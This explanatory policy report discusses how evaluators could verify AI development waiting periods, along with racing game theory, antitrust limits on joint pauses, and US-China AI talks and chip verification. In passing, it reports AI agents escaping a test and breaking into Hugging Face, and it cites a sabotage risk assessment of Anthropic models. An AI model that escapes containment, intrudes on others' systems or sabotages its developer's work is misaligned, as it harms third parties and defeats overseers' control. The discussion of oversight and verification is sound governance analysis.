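Redactions can work better than this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work or otherwise help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to say publicly what kind of information was missing, whether the reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced secrecy fairly against the public's interest, and whether they affected any disagreement. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. The review also improved the report. METR raised 23 issues with an earlier version and 12 with the final one, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

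Under the October terms, Anthropic can require METR to remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal the information. These terms are much better than a veto, but they might still have let Anthropic remove evidence on acceleration from the public report, because a broad reading of "how its models are built" could cover a lot of it.

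### Checking a waiting period

In the earlier example, a developer has just trained model B and must keep it out of work on its successor, C, for 90 days. Safety and security staff may still use B, while other researchers continue with the older model, A. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), the older model is only slightly behind the new one, so an evaluator would have to distinguish forbidden work with B from very similar, permitted work with A.

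The evaluator would first establish when the wait began. Developers save versions of a model throughout training, and one saved a week before the end may be almost as capable as the final version, so the rule has to specify which versions it covers. The evaluator could then use four kinds of evidence.

Access records show which people and AI agents used B, and when. The evaluator would compare them with the list of permitted users, and if agents belonging to the team designing C had used B on day 20, the breach would be obvious. The records are less helpful when a permitted user uses B for a permitted reason but the result is also useful for C. The evaluator would also have far too many requests to read, and would have to sample them. If one request in 100 broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one violation. If only one in 10,000 did,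 the evaluator would need to read about 30,000 requests for the same chance.

Records of compute use are better for finding large-scale violations. If the safety and security teams planned to use 2% of the company's compute to run B, but B is using 10%, somebody would have to explain the difference. Such figures need not be hard to obtain, since Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic gave METR a breakdown of its training compute. But an evaluator looking only at totals would miss small uses that matter, because B might need just a few minutes of computing to find a serious mistake in the plan for C.

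The evaluator could choose 20 decisions in the training plan for C and use research logs to trace who proposed each one and which experiments supported it. If one of those experiments relied on B during the wait, the company broke the rule. Anthropic's policy requires it to log and analyse all critical development work once it reaches its automated research threshold, so it should have many of these records. They would not capture everything people learn, though. A researcher who spends weeks testing B for safety may get an idea from it and later use that idea in C without remembering where it came from.

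Interviews help explain the other records. An evaluator can ask several teams about the same project and compare their answers with the logs. In its 2025 review, METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had acted as a whistleblower over the risk report. But employees know mainly about their own work and may know little about jobs that AI agents started themselves. Some may also hold back because they worry about their careers. METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic over eleven weeks, which is enough to understand a few teams but not the whole company. Comprehension audits would also test whether staff understand the work they approve.

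With all four, an evaluator would have a good chance of catching a company that was using B widely to develop C, which is also the use most likely to speed up research a great deal. The evaluator would probably miss a few isolated uses. Most of these would matter little, but in rare cases one could produce an idea that improves a whole method of training.

### When safety staff use the new model

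Safety work creates a harder problem. Suppose a safety researcher uses B during the wait to build a better grader, a program that detects when a model has cheated on a coding task. If the company trains C with this grader, C will be less likely to learn to cheat. C will probably also become a better programmer, because it will earn rewards only for solutions that really work.

The researcher had permission to use B, the project used little compute, the logs were accurate and everyone answered the evaluator honestly. The evaluator could know every fact and still be unable to tell whether the company had broken the rule, because the same work made C both safer and more capable.

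Lawmakers could avoid much of this by restricting where results go. Safety staff could use B as much as they liked, but nothing they made with it could enter C's training until the wait ended. The evaluator would then check which code and data had moved from one project to the other, which is much easier than judging what a piece of research was for. However, if the company started training C during the wait, it would have to do so without the better grader. An agency could allow exceptions for work that clearly made C safer, and record its reasons.

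A rule like this would be unusually easy to check, because a wait has dates and a list of permitted users, unlike the vague safety claims that Cotra criticises. It would be much harder to check whether the company used the time well, because the science of testing is young. Commenting on METR's new access at Anthropic, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

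### Voluntary and statutory access

An evaluator who finds a violation needs somebody to act on it. Anthropic's arrangement, OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, and bank supervision differ greatly here.

| | Anthropic's arrangement | OpenAI's proposed law | American bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR charged nothing for its acceleration assessment | Developers hire their own auditors; the government runs its own tests | Mainly banks, through fees they cannot negotiate |
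| Who may publish | METR, after any redactions | Developers, after their own redactions | Findings about individual banks are mostly confidential |
| Who can compel access | Nobody | The government, before a release | The agency, at any time |
| Who acts on a finding | Anthropic | The developer, since the testers cannot block a release | The agency |

Anthropic deserves credit for offering, within weeks, more access than any law requires. But it can withdraw the offer, and a company with something to hide would be the least likely to make one. A statute would cover companies whether or not they volunteer access.

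A statute would need to be better than the one OpenAI proposed. Khan notes that the annual audit in OpenAI's plan would test whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions fair, and that nobody would settle disputes over redactions. She suggests that companies file full, confidential versions of their reports with a regulator. This would also have helped with METR's assessment, since a government agency is not a rival developer.

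Congress might be able to get the missing evidence without a new law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could use a subpoena to get existing documents, and could work out what to ask for from METR's list of redacted evidence. Subpoenas would be a poor way to enforce a waiting period, because lawmakers would have to suspect a violation before they knew what to request.

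Amodei's November draft would be closer to bank supervision, because it combines mandatory embedded evaluators with an agency that can act on their findings. However, findings about banks stay mostly secret, and that secrecy is not worth copying. The public would learn more if evaluators could publish their conclusions, as METR does, while the agency received all the evidence.

Evaluators would also have to report quickly. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and it published its assessment a week later. At that pace, an evaluator who began on the first day of a 60-day wait would report more than three weeks after it ended, and long after the end of Anthropic's own 14-day wait. A team already working inside the company could be much faster, but only if it could take unfinished findings straight to the agency without first negotiating with the developer over what can be made public.

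## Would competing companies slow down together?

Embedded evaluators could tell companies whether their rivals were keeping a promise to slow down. But each company would still need a reason to make the promise, and to keep it even when it could gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when companies have such a reason.

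### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (how good it is at building AI) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution makes a team less likely to come first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

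A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams with zero enmity don't care who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. With *µ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

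| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

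When capabilities are public, the second-placed team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the gap in capability. The leader therefore cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the danger. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Narrow leads are the most dangerous, and Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

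This is a reason to keep some figures about developers' progress confidential. It is a much weaker reason to avoid verification, because an inspector could tell rivals that a company had kept its new model out of research without revealing how good the model was. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that trust and agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

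### Whether to start when a rival might

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models a narrower choice. Two players, either companies or countries, each decide whether to start full recursive self-improvement. A player gains 1 by starting, but each process started does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

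The best choice depends on *r*:

- Below 1/2, both players start, and both are better off than if neither had.
- Between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At Conitzer's value of 3/4, each player does better by starting whatever the other does, but both end up with −1/2 instead of 0.
- Above 1, starting hurts a player more than it helps, so neither should start even if the other does.

These results assume that the risks add up. If self-improving AI would either always end in disaster or never do so, and nobody knows which, a second process would add no danger. At an *r* of 3/2, each player would then do best by copying the other. If the other holds back, holding back gives 0 and starting gives −1/2. If the other has started, starting gives −1/2 and holding back gives −3/2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

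Conitzer compares competing AI companies to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the house is flammable and one tenant lights candles, it will burn down anyway, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer thinks people could drift into this situation by getting used to small candles and carrying on when only big ones are available, much as AI companies got used to pushing ahead with less dangerous systems.

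If the risks don't add up at all, no value of *r* produces a prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is below 1, both players gain by starting, and when it is above 1, neither wants to be first. The truth is probably somewhere between the two assumptions, as Conitzer says.

Competing companies might be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would break an agreement to slow down if it could get away with it, or in a stag hunt, where each would keep the agreement as long as it was confident that the others would. Their public statements cannot show which game they are in, because a company in either one would say that it was willing to slow down if its rivals did.

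Geoffrey Irving thinks the danger is already so great that companies no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he argues that it is no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier developer, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. He accepts that this depends on how dangerous the situation is.

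### Two companies and a 90-day wait

Suppose companies A and B have each trained a much better model. Each can wait 90 days before using its model for AI research, or rush and use it immediately. If both wait, each expects to make $10 billion. A company that rushes alone takes $6 billion of business from the other. Every decision to rush also costs each company an expected $2 billion from possible accidents.

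If A rushes alone, it makes 10 + 6 − 2 = $14 billion and B makes 10 − 6 − 2 = $2 billion. If both rush, neither takes business from the other, but both bear the two accident risks, so each makes 10 − 2 − 2 = $6 billion. Rushing therefore earns A an extra $4 billion whatever B does, although both would make more, $10 billion each, if neither rushed. The table shows how different conditions change A's choice, with A's payoff first in each pair.

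| Conditions (payoffs in billions of dollars) | Both wait | Only A rushes | Both rush | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident cost of 2 for each rush | 10, 10 | 14, 2 | 6, 6 | Rush |
| The same, with an expected fine of 5 for rushing | 10, 10 | 9, 2 | 1, 1 | Wait |
| Accident cost of 7 for each rush | 10, 10 | 9, −3 | −4, −4 | Wait |
| Accident cost of 7 in total, whether one company rushes or both | 10, 10 | 9, −3 | 3, 3 | Copy B |

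A fine deters a breach if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds $4 billion. The fine therefore has to be more than $20 billion if the chance of detection is 20%, but about $4.5 billion is enough if the chance is 90%. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be too small even if inspectors caught every breach.

Better verification can help even without a fine if the companies expect to compete over several more models. B could promise to wait as long as A does, and to rush every later model if it catches A cheating. One breach gains A $4 billion, but detection costs it $4 billion on each later model. At a 90% chance of detection, A's expected loss exceeds its gain if there are at least two later models. At 20%, there must be more than five. B would also have to learn of the breach, which it might not if evaluators avoid comparing companies in public.

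This kind of agreement fails if A thinks the next model will decide the race, since A then has no later models to lose money on. A company close to full recursive self-improvement might well think so, so a voluntary agreement could be weakest at that stage, when it is most needed.

Companies that fear disaster enough can slow down without fines or promises. If each company that rushes adds $7 billion to both companies' accident costs, A waits even if B rushes. If one company rushing does all the damage and a second adds none, A waits only if it expects B to wait. In that case, if B still thinks the accident cost is $2 billion, B will rush and so will A.

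Two companies could both fear recursive self-improvement and still disagree about what the dangers are and when it is safe to begin. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

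### How Anthropic's rivals responded

Amodei's September essay quickly won support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, among those who agreed. The Business Times (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* that it was unclear how far the companies would limit themselves.

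A company in a prisoner's dilemma wants its rivals to slow down, so it has every reason to endorse a slowdown without slowing down itself. The companies' later actions are therefore better evidence than their endorsements.

OpenAI had already paused some training in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face. But thezvi reports that Altman still wanted to release Astra soon and that the company was not interested in an extended pause. According to Basu, OpenAI launched products in late September that were meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Amodei's November essay by calling for shared limits on capability. They were still calling for such limits more than two months after the September endorsements, which suggests that the companies had not agreed on any.

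Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a company that continued to compete. Hassabis endorsed a slower pace in September, but Koray Kavukcuoglu had replaced him as head of the laboratory in August. In an interview published on November 29, the day before Amodei's second essay, Kavukcuoglu said that leading in AI was the company's top priority and that reaching artificial general intelligence first was its fixed goal. The interview appears in Arabic in Morris (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*.

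According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Kavukcuoglu credited AI self-improvement for the recent jump in Google DeepMind's capabilities and its faster releases. Google had released four new Gemini models in recent months and was again competing with Anthropic at the top of the industry's rankings. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that Gemini was finished, and Gemini researchers said they pinned the report up at their desks as motivation.

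Kavukcuoglu gave no figures for how much self-improvement had contributed, and he had a product to promote. He also said that Google would not give up human oversight completely, because of the danger of losing control. Still, if he is right about what produced the jump, a waiting period would take away what helped Google catch up, so Google has little reason to volunteer for one.

Musk gave his endorsement while his rocket company, SpaceX, was increasing its spending on AI. He and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed the White House Accord later that month. At the signing, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Meta had made a stronger promise in 2025, to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold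 and the company could not reduce the danger. In August Senator Bernie Sanders cited that promise, along with similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, in a letter demanding that all three companies pause.

In 2026, OpenAI slowed down on its own after an accident, and Anthropic did so when it already considered the danger serious. This fits the model, in which waiting is worthwhile even if rivals rush, provided an accident would do enough harm. But both delays were short, and neither shows that a company would keep waiting while a competitor overtook it.

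### What shareholders want

After its stock market listing, Anthropic also had public shareholders to satisfy. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Suppose a company valued at $2 trillion has a new model that would add $20 billion a year to its revenue. A six-week delay would postpone about $2.3 billion of that revenue, or roughly 0.1% of the company's value. If the delay let a rival permanently take 5% of the company's value, shareholders would lose $100 billion. They should therefore worry much more about losing the lead than about the delay itself, and a delay that applied to every competitor should bother them far less.

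Anthropic's share price rose in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, so it offers little evidence of shareholder pressure so far. But the company was still amending its prospectus on November 10, so the shares had been trading for three weeks at most by then. Nobody yet knows how shareholders would react if Anthropic waited and then lost customers to Gemini.

Investors do not always reward companies for moving fast on AI. Morris reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. Investors might welcome a joint slowdown that let every company spend less on chips. But Alphabet's executives fear that AI will reduce the profits from Google's search engine, and they hope better models will win users back. Shareholders who want lower spending can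 still punish a company for falling behind.

Staying private does not remove the pressure, because private investors also want a return. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, and shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit just because the company had slowed down. They could still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for compute and would reduce the value of employees' shares.

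Governments face this pressure too. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth was in the same shares. A slowdown that frightened investors could therefore hurt many voters' savings.

### When an agreement to wait could be illegal

Antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together, even if they all wanted to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they automatically treat a few kinds as illegal, such as agreements among competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a joint pause in that category, because the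 companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

Safety might not be a defence even if a court considered the reasons. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault" on the law's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the dangers are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

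An agreement on a waiting period would be easier to defend than an agreement to delay products, because each company could still sell its new model while keeping it out of research. It would still carry some antitrust risk. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to delay developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

The risk depends a great deal on how companies cooperate. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others. They pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three versions:

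- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies formally agree with one another to pause, they run the greatest risk of automatic condemnation.

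Features such as firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause effective, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists. In the two-company example, removing them would leave A and B free to rush.

Cooperating on safety research is much safer legally than agreeing to slow down. Felstead (2025) lists joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources as forms of cooperation in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, but thinks fear of antitrust action may deter even these. Sharing a way to detect deceptive models does not restrict what anyone builds. Companies should be more careful about sharing launch dates or plans for buying compute, which could help them coordinate for profit.

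### What governments could approve

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, opened a joint inquiry in 2026 into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies could use the guidance to explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal. This would reassure companies somewhat, but the guidance would not bind courts, state officials or private plaintiffs.

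Policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests a stronger form of approval under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president's officials approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. As thezvi quotes the plan, the companies would form a consortium to share safety practices, report incidents and fund an independent organisation for outside evaluations. The consortium would also monitor internal deployment and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays.

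An approved agreement could take effect much sooner than a new law, but the administration would have to support it. David Sacks has already accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to form a cartel. His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also save the companies money and protect the current leaders from challengers. Officials could reduce that danger by limiting the agreement to the use of new models in AI research, publishing its terms and giving it an expiry date. The agreement should not let companies discuss prices or divide customers among themselves.

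Legislation would largely solve the antitrust problem. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait, they could comply without agreeing on anything with one another. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but thought in June that it was the least likely in the near term.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Unilateral delay | Industry agreement | Common legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cost | Falls on the company that waits | Small if every major rival joins and complies | Small if the rule covers every major rival |
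| Antitrust risk | Very low | High without government approval | Very low |
| Who checks | The company, or evaluators it invites | Evaluators that all members accept | An agency with legal access |
| Consequence of breaking it | Damage to reputation | Other members may stop waiting | Fines or a blocked model |
| Main obstacle | Rivals catch up | One major developer refuses to join | Congress and the president must agree |

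A company with a lead can delay alone for a few weeks, and the events of 2026 make that look more feasible than a simple prisoner's dilemma suggests. A delay of several months would probably use up any American developer's lead. After that, the company would be relying on its board and shareholders to accept second place.

An industry agreement needs only a few members, so it is easier to negotiate than most agreements. But Anthropic and OpenAI could not make it work without Google DeepMind, which has its own chips and a new lead to defend, one that its chief credits to AI self-improvement. Government approval would remove a legal excuse for refusing, but it would not give Google a commercial reason to join.

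A common legal rule is the most promising of the three because it works in either game. In a prisoner's dilemma, large fines make cheating unprofitable. In a stag hunt, the rule assures each company that the others will wait. Congress would have to set the fines far above those in today's disclosure laws. Until it acts, an approved agreement with outside verification would be a useful temporary measure, provided that Google joined.

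## Would the United States and China hold to a common pace?

Congress can make every American developer wait, but it has no power over their closest foreign competitors, which are in China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and their governments discussed AI each time but did not agree to slow it down.

### Three summits

After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump said the two sides had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" against biological, nuclear and cyber dangers, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helps lead the talks, described a narrower aim of developing best practices to keep AI models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Relations between the two governments were strained, and *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship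 summit* (Axios, 2026) reports that a memo from Trump's science adviser had just accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

During trade talks in September, US and Chinese officials held what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). They discussed sharing information about risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25.

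None of the eight items on China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), limits AI development. The seventh sets up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses Trump's term "super intelligence". The other items on the Chinese list cover matters such as Iran, tariffs and drugs.

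Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue still came "without a commitment to slow AI development" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement, but reports that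 Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Even a detailed version would not limit how fast companies could train models.

### What a hotline can do

The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick warning could correct that mistake and help the bank defend itself.

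As of mid-November, however, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline for accidents also might not be used to report that AI is speeding up AI research, because faster research is not an accident.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit long-range nuclear missiles until 1972. The hotline may have helped them get used to dealing with each other, which *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also recommends. But if full recursive self-improvement is two or three years away, nine years is far too long to wait for an agreement on limits.

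### What each government wants

China's public statements are mostly about who should write the rules. On September 28 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for a fair system of global AI governance centred on the United Nations and said China was ready to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua's Japanese service (2026) reported. Asked on November 16 about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, his colleague Mao Ning said that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai. Xi's call for human control is more directly about safety, but a government can favour both human control and rapid development.

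Some Chinese scientists have been more specific. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The group included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. This red line would rule out a fully automatic improvement loop, but a company could comply by having a person approve each step, however fast the steps came. The agreement also doesn't bind the Chinese government.

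In public, the United States has been more reluctant than China. Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump wanted to preserve American leadership, which was his reason for resisting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules he thought could constrain AI. But China is behind, so it has less to lose by talking about restraint, and it has not publicly offered to limit its own developers.

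The two governments would probably also want different kinds of limit. The United States would have reason to reject a wait that applied only to models advancing the world's frontier, because it would let China catch up, and China would have reason to reject a wait that applied to every developer, because it would leave China second.

Salvador, a fellow at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, is more hopeful about American politics. He cites a poll in which 77% of respondents supported a deal with China to stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 9% opposed it. But such a deal is much easier to support than slowing down American companies.

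### How long the lead would last

Without a deal, the United States could slow down alone only as long as its lead lasted. In late 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but the gap may have changed since.

Open-weight models give the clearest view of the gap between American and Chinese AI, because outsiders can test the strongest Chinese ones. Axios found in 2026 that these were closing the gap. But companies in both countries may keep their best models to themselves. The gap between internal models matters more for how AI speeds up AI research, and it could be longer or shorter than the public one.

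Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind". He has an interest in showing that American policy works. Even if he is right about chips, China's models may not be years behind, because Chinese developers can partly make up for weaker chips with more efficient algorithms, rented foreign computers or distillation from American models.

How long American developers could slow down alone and still stay ahead depends on the size of their lead and how much they slow. If Chinese developers keep advancing at a steady pace and American developers advance at a fraction *f* of that pace, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *f*) months.

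| American lead at the start | Full stop | Half the Chinese pace | Three quarters of the Chinese pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

A six-month lead would therefore allow two years of moderate slowing but a complete pause of only six months. The usable time is shorter because an American government would probably speed up again well before the lead reached zero, and theft could eliminate the lead immediately.

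Under this formula, the lead that American developers would lose by slowing down also depends on whether Chinese research has sped up. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. If American developers generally were now going twice as fast as Chinese ones, they could halve their speed without losing any of their lead, but they would lose six months of it in a year if Chinese developers had sped up just as much. METR assessed Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't establish whether Chinese developers have sped up.

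A joint slowdown could last longer than one by the United States alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these rough figures, a full stop would last about four times as long with China's agreement as without it.

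### Checking for large training runs

Neither government would take the other's word that it was keeping to the agreed pace. Amodei's September essay lists verifying compliance as a challenge for any deal with authoritarian governments, and Salvador wants technical checks so that the United States does not have to rely on trust. Most proposed checks are meant to find advanced chips, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model and only a few companies can make them.

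**Chip and data-centre registers.** Manufacturers would record the serial number and buyer of every new advanced chip, and owners would report where they installed it and when they sold it. Governments would have to use sales records, mandatory reports and intelligence to find the chips already in use. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of sites and count the chips.

A register shows who has enough chips for a large training run, but even a small error can leave out enough chips for one. Suppose a country has a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and the register misses 1% of them. Running at 40% capacity, those 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in just under ten months.

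**Power monitoring.** Satellites can spot large power lines, substations and cooling equipment, and heat can show whether a site is busy. To finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s at the same 40% of capacity. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes use, and would be hard to hide. But a run of 10^24 operations, the threshold for the ban in the Institute's draft treaty, would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts to finish in the same time, comparable to a large supermarket's power use. Power use also doesn't show what the chips are computing.

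Network monitoring could help show whether a data centre is training a model. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange updates, while chips answering users' questions work in smaller groups with much less traffic between them. Devices on the data centre's cables could measure traffic without reading its contents, and sustained heavy traffic between many groups would suggest training. But this signal is getting weaker as developers learn to train with less communication.

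Inspectors inside a data centre can compare the chips with the register, examine the cabling and ask for logs. A right of challenge inspection would also let one country demand access to a suspicious site at short notice. The Institute's researchers think inspectors would need continuing physical access at first because the alternative is not ready.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a design in which chips record their own work. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts and check that the results match the snapshots. If a chip's snapshots matched no declared run, inspectors would know that somebody had used it for undeclared training.

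This would give strong evidence about training if nobody could tamper with the chips. But each country would have to trust hardware that the other might control. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied installing any. American inspectors would have equal reason to doubt a monitoring device designed in China.

### Why research is harder to see

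These methods work best on large training runs, but faster AI research depends at least as much on small experiments and on what existing models do.

| Method | A large training run | Algorithmic research | Internal use of an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Show who could do one | No | No |
| Power monitoring | Shows that a large site is busy | No | No |
| Network monitoring | Often | Only very large experiments | May show that a model is running, but not why |
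| Inspections | Yes, with access to machines and logs | Sometimes, through records and interviews | Only if inspectors can read the model's work |
| Mechanisms in chips | Yes, if nobody can tamper with them | Only large experiments | Could show which model is running, but not why |

An AI agent looking for a better training method and a chatbot helping a student are both trained models producing text, so the chips running them look much the same from outside. Modern training also resembles ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time attempting tasks.

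A 60-day waiting period in the form Amodei wants for American law would therefore be very hard to verify between countries. An embedded evaluator can at least ask why staff used a new model, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's officials read its leading companies' research logs. The Institute's researchers concede that even their own checks could leak sensitive information.

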